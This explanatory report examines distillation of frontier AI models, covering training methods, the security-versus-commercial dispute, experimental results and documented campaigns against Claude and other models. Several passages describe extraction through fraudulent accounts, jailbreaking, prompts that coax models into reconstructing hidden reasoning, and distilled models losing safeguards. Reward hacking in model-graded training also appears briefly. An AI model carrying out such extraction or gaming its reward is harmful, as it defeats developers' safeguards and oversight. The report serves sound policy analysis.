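# Distillation from frontier AI models: safety risk, commercial harm, and how the risk scales

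## What distillation is and why its harm is disputed

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller or weaker. Laboratories have used the technique for more than a decade to make cheap versions of expensive models. It became a political issue after US developers accused Chinese competitors of using it without permission on frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese firms in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). US agencies and developers describe such campaigns as a security threat. Critics see the dispute as commercial rivalry and think the security case is overstated.

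Distillers copy through an API (application programming interface), which customers use to send prompts to a model and receive answers. Customers never receive the model itself, which is a file of learned numbers called weights or parameters. Distillation therefore cannot steal a model wholesale, as Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The distiller gets training data and still has to build a model with it.

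### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the original method and tested it on image and speech recognition. It trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, because those given to wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. A student can't learn this from the label "BMW" alone.

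Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The student then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, summed over all possible outputs y:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

This is zero only when the two distributions agree. Hinton and colleagues wrote their objective as a cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) · log q(y). The two measures differ by the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, so the same student minimises both. Hinton and colleagues also raised a "temperature" setting during training to flatten both models' distributions, because otherwise the most informative probabilities are too close to zero to have any effect.

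The method worked well on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the output probabilities of a large network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

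An ordinary API does not return these probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, treats generated text as all a distiller can get from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same point and says that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data. The distiller sends a prompt x, receives an answer y, and trains the student to make that answer more probable by maximising log q(y | x). This is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce example answers, using examples from a stronger model.

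A vocabulary of three words is enough to show the difference. Suppose the prompt is "After the run she drank some", and the two models start out like this:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| juice | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| gravel | 0.05 | 0.30 |

When the student has the full distribution, the divergence is about 0.26, and the first training step changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the columns: water goes up by 0.30, juice down by 0.05, and gravel down by 0.25. The student learns that juice is a plausible answer and gravel is not. Through the API, it receives only one word, most likely "water". If so, the step is +0.60 for water and −0.30 for each of the others, which penalizes juice and gravel equally.

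If the distiller asks the same question thousands of times, the average step approaches +0.30, −0.05 and −0.25, so sampled text is a noisy estimate of the same target. But real answers run to hundreds of words, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so no one can sample more than a tiny fraction of them.

Such a thin signal does little to protect the teacher's owner. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained small translation models on one output per sentence, the most probable translation a search of the teacher found. For the German–English pair, that output accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Students trained on it still did better on English-to-German translation than students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word.

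The most valuable text for distillation is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before their final answer. It shows a student model how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Many developers now hide these traces, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's to users because it feared distillation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an alternative to fine-tuning on someone else's text. The student model attempts tasks itself, and training rewards it when a check confirms success, for instance when its program passes the tests. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's text cannot replace them.

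### Where permission ends

AI labs routinely distil their own models. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster, cheaper option. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4 and distilled them all into one. Qwen3's developers found that distilling their small models took about a tenth of the computing hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner says most people regard this as legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

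Competitors also distil each other's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk first replied that AI companies generally distil other AI companies, then conceded "Partly" (Lambert, *The distillation panic*, Interconnects, 2026).

Since the training is the same in every case, the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate distillation has to rest on permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, likewise states that "the key distinction is authorization." The terms of the large US platforms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Distillation that breaks such terms, or the rules on who may have access, is unauthorised; US sources call it "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". The campaigns Anthropic described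 broke both kinds of rule, because the company does not sell access to Claude in China and the accounts were fraudulent.

Lambert dislikes the vocabulary. Developers have largely left the ban on competing models unenforced, and he thinks the wrongdoing is the use of false identities and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving up what its developer meant to withhold. He also gives a case that is hard to classify. A team uses GPT's answers to train a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the tool over a large number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. No test of "authorisation" easily settles whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and the answer matters if penalties depend on it.

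### Two accounts of the harm

The safety argument depends on where a model's protections are located. Some are in the weights, where training has given the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others are external safeguards that run on the owner's systems, such as output filters, account checks and usage monitoring. The International AI Safety Report (2025) says developers layer the two so that one failure does not leave a model unprotected. A distiller collects the model's answers, which do not contain the external safeguards, so the distilled model does not inherit them.

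The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors can reproduce a model's core abilities without its safety measures. In its example, the student model picks up the teacher's coding skill, which is useful for cyberattacks, but learns little or nothing of its safety training. Anthropic made the same argument on the same day in February 2026, saying that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or mount cyberattacks. Foreign laboratories could feed the unprotected abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and if they published the weights, the abilities would spread beyond any government's control. The mechanism is clear and the stakes are high if the argument is right, but neither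 document reports a test of a distilled model, so the claim that the safeguards are lost is an inference.

The opposing view is that this is a fight over intellectual property and market position. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillers take nothing from inside a company's systems. They receive the same kind of output as any legitimate customer, and breaking a contract does not in itself amount to theft. Sokhansanj also argues that frontier developers trained their own models on the commons of human knowledge, and that broad new rights to stop others from learning from a model's behaviour would entrench the few leading companies. Lambert adds that a crackdown could deprive US academics and small firms of the open Chinese models they build on. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report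 that China's Commerce Ministry went further, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and the US allegations an attempt to suppress competition. Sokhansanj accepts that stronger measures could be justified if research showed that distillation spreads dangerous abilities, but thinks nobody yet knows how much it contributes.

Both accounts can be true of the same campaign, and official statements conflate them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Its executive summary discusses the extraction of proprietary capabilities, the time and money rivals save, and the threat to US technological leadership, but does not mention weapons. Evidence that a country's lead is shrinking does not show that anyone is in more danger of an attack,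 though its government may reasonably care about the lead.

### The test of marginal risk

The most useful tool for assessing the harm of distillation comes from the earlier debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of such models as the danger they add beyond what closed models or existing technologies like web search already allow. The assessment has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states the assumptions. The researchers applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

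Marginal risk differs by threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated detection of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. The first judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected such judgements to change as capabilities grew. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a model adds little risk if it only provides what is already easy to get elsewhere, but reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

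The marginal risk of distillation is the danger with it minus the danger without it, and it depends largely on timing. Suppose a company uses distillation to reach a dangerous ability in March. Its own research would have taken until September, but an unrelated open-weight model reaches the same level in June. For anyone who could use that other model, distillation has added three months of exposure. Those months might matter a great deal if defenders needed them to repair vulnerable software, or hardly at all. The capability lag is therefore worth tracking. This is the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and another class of models matching it. For open-weight models, the lag was already less than a year in November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report.

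So the safety argument needs four things to hold together:

1. The dangerous ability passes from teacher to student.
2. The safeguards do not pass with it, or do not survive.
3. Someone who would do harm gets the use of the student.
4. That person could not have had the same ability as soon by another route.

Commercial harm requires only the first of these conditions and some customers who switch, so a count of copied exchanges, however large, is better evidence of lost revenue than of catastrophe. Sokhansanj's proposed research agenda for the US government's AI testing centre includes similar questions about whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it strips safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would give the same help.

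The third and fourth conditions tend to conflict. A company with the engineers and chips to turn millions of answers into a strong model would probably have built one anyway, so distillation mostly saves it time. A small group planning an attack could not have built such a model. It might manage a narrow distillation of its own, but it would probably gain far more from a distilled model that someone else had trained and released openly. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or watch how people use them, and Kapoor and colleagues note that users can fine-tune away any remaining refusals. These problems apply to every open-weight model, so when a distilled model is released openly, distillation itself adds danger mainly by making the released model more capable and available sooner.

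## How one model's answers become another model's abilities

A distilled model can endanger people only if a dangerous ability passes from teacher to student. How much passes depends on what the distiller asks the teacher to do. The Center for a New American Security (2026), in a report also titled *Adversarial Distillation*, lists four uses for the teacher: generating examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading the student's attempts.

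These uses can serve either stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and picks up broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, mainly with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Four uses of a teacher

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used all four in a small experiment and measured what most of them contributed. They wanted their student, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, to get better at answering questions about long, unfamiliar documents. Their main test, CL-bench, counts a task as solved only if the reply meets every item on a checklist. The student initially solved 13.7% of the tasks.

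To generate examples, a distiller gives the teacher a topic, a document or a few sample questions, and the teacher returns new problems and answers. Wu and colleagues collected 3,515 public documents and had a model rewrite each one with new names and numbers, to make answering from memory harder. The same model then wrote questions about the documents, with a marking checklist for each, so nobody had to annotate anything by hand. The weak point is that the student improves mainly at the kinds of task the distiller thought to ask about. Models also tend to invent easy material. Wu and colleagues found that documents written entirely by models were logically simple and similar to one another, and that training on them helped little. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), says that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of the work.

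To collect reasoning traces, the distiller sends the teacher hard problems and keeps its working as well as its answers. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 9,625 traces and answers from a much larger Qwen model, which raised its score to 22.8%. A random thousand of these examples was enough to reach 20.2%. The researchers left the traces unedited because they found that polished versions worked less well. This method fails when the teacher's owner hides the traces, and Lambert thinks data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Distillers can sometimes trick a model into revealing its traces, according to the Center for a New American Security. Traces can also contain mistakes. A distiller can discard those that end in a wrong answer, but only for problems that have a known answer.

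Data cleaning narrows a set of candidate examples to a smaller, better one. Wu and colleagues had the teacher answer each question twice, with and without the document. They kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the checklist, the answer without it met no more than 30%, and the two were at least 40 points apart. About a third of the questions failed. The researchers then compared two training sets of 3,000 examples each. The student scored 19.17% with the filtered set and 17.75% with the unfiltered one, a modest gain. Cleaning cannot add an ability that the data lacks, and any mistakes the judging model makes end up in the training set.

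In grading, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, usually using a reference answer or a checklist. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as the reward. A simple rule can grade a sum and a compiler can help grade a program, but some tasks need a capable model as the grader. The Center's example is judging whether someone has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking any of its features. A grade contains far less information than a trace because it is one number for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

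The usual failure in grading is reward hacking, in which the student finds ways to score well without doing the task. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided model-based rewards for most reasoning tasks. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of a later training stage. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a round of reinforcement learning with a model as grader raised the student's score from 22.8% to 24.6%, but its answers also grew much longer and failed slightly more of the checklist items that penalise made-up content.

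### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to copy a chatbot relied mostly on its ordinary replies. In 2023, open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna fine-tuned small models on text from OpenAI's systems, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained imitators of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

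But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training them on more ChatGPT conversations did not help. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers without expertise missed the errors it hid. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a set of replies a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT's pre-training data could convey only a small part of what ChatGPT had learned from that data.

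Narrow copying worked much better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling those in one benchmark, and a model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. Starting from a larger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data.

Reasoning models made it possible to copy a model's reasoning as well as its answers. A chatbot's reply in 2023 mostly gave a conclusion. A model such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1 works through a problem for thousands of tokens, checking its steps and correcting mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers think that human-written solutions often omit these checks and corrections, and are therefore worse training material.

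In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, four of them built on Qwen2.5. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, their training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. The Center for a New American Security gives 6.4 billion, which does not match DeepSeek's table. About 600,000 examples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several solutions and kept only the correct ones. Mathematics and code made up more than 90% of the tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the smaller models on this text, without reinforcement learning.

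The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

AIME is a hard mathematics contest for US high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but on GPQA Diamond it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small students seem to have learned how to work through mathematics problems much more readily than they learned scientific knowledge, which fits what Gudibande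 and colleagues found in 2023.

The table does not show how the students scored before distillation. In a more informative second experiment, DeepSeek trained the same 32B base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 (91.6% against 94.3%) and GPQA (55.0% against 62.1%). The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also reports significant further gains from applying reinforcement learning after distillation.

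DeepSeek's experiment showed that a few billion tokens of the right text can transfer a large part of a difficult skill to a much smaller model. But DeepSeek used almost 30 times as much text as the largest imitation set of 2023, started from stronger base models and discarded wrong solutions. It also concentrated on two subjects in which software can often check an answer, so its success resembles the narrow copying that had already worked. These differences make it too simple to say that reasoning traces overturned the 2023 result.

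### How much computing power it saves

A developer can reach a given level of ability by using more compute for training or by distilling a model that is already at that level. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. It concluded that distillation could perhaps get them close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would in effect shrink to a 2.5-fold one.

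The estimate rests on three pieces of evidence. The first is the set of student models distilled from R1. To match their scores without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Because the two results differ so much, Epoch AI doubted that either was a good measure of general ability.

The second is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time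 in head-to-head comparisons, but the mini models are quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and its conclusion weak. One comparison is in tokens and another is in parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. Epoch AI also expects the benefits to shrink when the student is very small, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and perform worse elsewhere. Leading companies could also stop selling access to their best models, and a distiller would still have to do its own reinforcement learning.

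The mini models' results may also overstate what a customer could gain by copying text through an API, because OpenAI has its teachers' weights and full probabilities. The R1 students are better evidence. DeepSeek describes training them by ordinary fine-tuning on generated samples, contrary to a note in Epoch AI's essay that says they learned from full probabilities. Any customer able to see a teacher's reasoning traces could do the same fine-tuning.

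Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. The Center for a New American Security points out that outsiders have neither the developers' base models nor their data, and that training both versions at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. "Several-fold" is therefore a reasonable working estimate, but it could easily be wrong for any particular model.

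### Why reinforcement learning may shrink the benefit

Some researchers think the value of distillation is falling because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that copied data mostly goes into an early stage of post-training, where it gives the student a first grasp of how to reason. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. Another model's text can do harm at that stage because the student would not have written it. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, and Millidge calls such data a fantastic starting point, though one a developer could manage without.

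The training method behind *DeepSeek-R1* makes clear what a starting point is for. The student answers each question 16 times, and each attempt receives a reward r, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in the group is 1 − (1 − p)^16. At p = 0.1%, this is about 1.6%, so nearly all the computation is wasted. At p = 5%, it is about 56%. A small amount of copied data that raises p from 0.1% to 5% therefore gives the same training run roughly 35 times as many groups the student can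 learn from.

A student model can gain the same abilities without copying another model's answers. Millidge notes that a developer can sample many attempts, keep the rare successes and fine-tune the student on those, which takes some extra compute. A developer can also pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as US laboratories do on a large scale. Millidge thinks Chinese companies could do the same, and that they distil mainly because it is cheaper. The harder problems are building varied training tasks and checks that the student cannot cheat.

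The best evidence for this view is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with no copied examples. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the experiment was not perfectly clean. DeepSeek therefore also trained a 7B Qwen model that had come out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary version.

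Lambert similarly concluded in August 2026 that distillation matters less than it used to. Fine-tuning sets contain about a million prompts, and they are the start of a long process of filtering, further data generation and extensive reinforcement learning. When developers did less of that later work, fine-tuning contributed more to the model's final performance.

This argument is strongest for large, well-equipped developers. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek tried the same approach early in the project on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Wu and colleagues found that their 35B student gained most from copying its teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces raised its score by 9.1 points, and reinforcement learning afterward added another 1.8. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 3.2 points, but Wu and colleagues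 used little of it by the standards of a leading laboratory, so the comparison may not hold at larger scale.

They also tested whether the choice of teacher still matters after reinforcement learning, and the results were mixed. Students of two different teachers scored 19.8% and 22.8% after fine-tuning, then 24.5% and 24.6% after reinforcement learning, so the gap between them almost disappeared. On a related test that was less like the training data, the gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7.

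A teacher can also take part in reinforcement learning by writing the problems. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes training on physics problems from a frontier model as indirect distillation, because the teacher's ability in physics limits what the student can learn from them. This method does not use the teacher's reasoning traces, so hiding them does not prevent it.

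The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation was now happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert replied that model graders are messy, that the gain would not be large, and that nobody could afford to use the strongest models this way. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude in something like a reinforcement learning pipeline, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have had much effect. His point about cost is persuasive for routine grading, especially as Wu and colleagues got useful grades from a model that anyone can download. It is weaker for long, complex tasks where only a frontier model can tell good work from bad, and neither side offers measurements for those.

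A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two kinds of training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them, and these scores replace the reward from checking the final answer. Scoring every token gives the student far more guidance than one grade per attempt. But this version needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which an ordinary API does not return. It is therefore better suited to companies distilling their own models, or to anyone using an open-weight teacher, than to someone copying Claude or GPT through an API.

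Lambert himself says copying is likely to help most when a model first moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect suitable prompts, get a frontier model's solutions and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. In this situation p is close to zero, so a starting point makes the most difference. Copied data should therefore matter most for abilities that the student almost never shows by itself, and much less for those it already shows now and then.

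### Why a stronger teacher can make a student worse

One might expect the best available model to be the best teacher, but experiments often find otherwise. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces. They then averaged the students' scores over four mathematics benchmarks. The table shows some of the teachers and two of the students, in per cent:

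| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

QwQ-32B was weaker than R1 but a better teacher for the smaller student. GPT-OSS-120B was stronger than QwQ-32B but a much worse teacher for both students, which Yang and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns unfamiliar to Qwen students. A teacher's ability still matters, since the weakest teacher in the table produced the weakest students.

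They explain the results by saying that a useful trace has to be new to the student but not too far from what it would write itself. They measure this using each token's surprisal and rank. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave the token, so an unexpected token has a high surprisal. Rank is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The score for the whole trace is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better.

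Three example tokens show how the score works. A token that the student already expected, with a probability of 90% and rank 1, has a ratio of about 9.5. A token with a probability of 1% and rank 40 has a ratio of about 8.7. A token that was unlikely but still plausible to the student, with a probability of 10% and rank 2, has a ratio of only 0.9. Across the five students, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with performance after training.

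A teacher and student can be mismatched in size or in reasoning style. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), a 7B student scored 48.9 after learning from a large teacher's reasoning and 42.3 after learning from a small teacher's, but a 3B student scored almost the same with the large teacher (39.7) as with the small one (39.4). *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers of almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. With the briefer teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because the shortened reasoning left out steps the student needed.

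A student can do worse than it would have with another teacher, and can even end up worse than it was before training. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), mild fine-tuning raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 44.8% to 51.2%. Aggressive fine-tuning lowered it to 42.0%, and cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 43.6% to 36.4%. The theoretical explanation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is that fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. A student can therefore lose useful strategies that are missing from its teacher's examples. In the accompanying experiment, examples from a Qwen teacher caused much broader losses in a Gemma student than in a Qwen one.

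Some of this damage seems to come from the teacher's wording. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared training text in the teacher's words with the same content in the student's own words. Training on the student's own words preserved more of the student's accuracy on GPQA but transferred the intended behaviour less strongly. On-policy distillation avoids the problem because the student never has to imitate the teacher's text. When *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* used its damaged model as the teacher for on-policy distillation, the new student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests, reaching 43.0% on MMLU.

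The mismatch does not always occur. Mistral, the French developer, found in *Ministral 3* (2026) that a weaker teacher gave better results in pre-training, but the stronger one was better in post-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports that weaker teachers can help in pre-training. A poorly matched teacher may still be useful. Of the three teachers Wu and colleagues tried for fine-tuning, the strongest produced the weakest student, but that student still improved from 13.7% to 19.7%.

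A distiller can also test for a mismatch before doing any fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues could pick out suitable teachers from a small sample of traces. The best teacher may well be a model that anyone can download. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to make use of the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. If so, cutting off access to the newest frontier model would set a distiller back less than the gap in ability between that model and the open ones suggests.

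## What the documented campaigns took and what it contributed

US companies' reports on the campaigns against them are much better evidence of what distillers took than of how much it helped. The companies can count the requests they receive and often work out who sent them, but they can't see what the senders did with the answers. Nobody can inspect both the teacher and the student in these campaigns, as researchers could in the experiments described above.

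### The developers' disclosures

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation of their models in February 2026, as Lawfare noted. Anthropic gave the most detail. The 16 million exchanges it counted came from three campaigns of very different sizes, which Anthropic described as follows:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
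| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against checklists, censorship-safe answers | request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

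An agentic model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Nothing in the table is a weapons skill, although coding ability can also help with cyberattacks.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which yields a substitute for a hidden reasoning trace. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign. Other DeepSeek prompts asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

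All three companies used fraudulent accounts and commercial services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its post does not include the underlying records, and SCSP treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The metadata is good evidence of who sent the requests if it is as Anthropic describes.

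The other two companies disclosed less. According to the Center for a New American Security, Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at a model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillers who changed their methods as OpenAI's protections changed.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it said operators affiliated with Alibaba were behind more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September it said it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as Internazionale reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude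 models* (2026). By then the count for Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the same story. The periods overlap, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

### From exchanges to training data

An exchange can be a one-line reply or an hour of programming, so the counts say little until someone converts them into tokens. Writing in Interconnects on the February disclosure, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives:

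16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens
16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150–400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had about 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. The two companies could therefore have collected enough text for a very large fine-tuning set, and Lambert accepts that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

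The same assumption gives very different results for the different campaigns. The last column compares each with the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train the small students of R1:

| Campaign | Estimated tokens | Multiple of the R1 set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.3–0.9 |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 8–20 |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 30–76 |
| Alibaba, April–June | 288–720 billion | 67–167 |
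| Alibaba, May–July | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 350–880 |

DeepSeek's share of the February total is smaller than the R1 set, although the Center for a New American Security wrote that the total would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. The claim is roughly true of MiniMax. Lambert called DeepSeek's campaign negligible for the company's next model and probably the work of a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. "Negligible" may be slightly too strong, since 150,000 well-chosen reasoning traces would be almost a fifth as many examples as R1's students learned from. But some of DeepSeek's requests were for grades or rewritten political questions, and a model can learn far less from those than from reasoning traces.

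All these estimates depend on the assumed length. Using 5,355 tokens, the average length of an R1 training example, lowers the total for Moonshot and MiniMax to about 88 billion tokens. The estimates may also include some text more than once, because a coding agent typically sends many requests during one task, and each repeats much of the earlier conversation.

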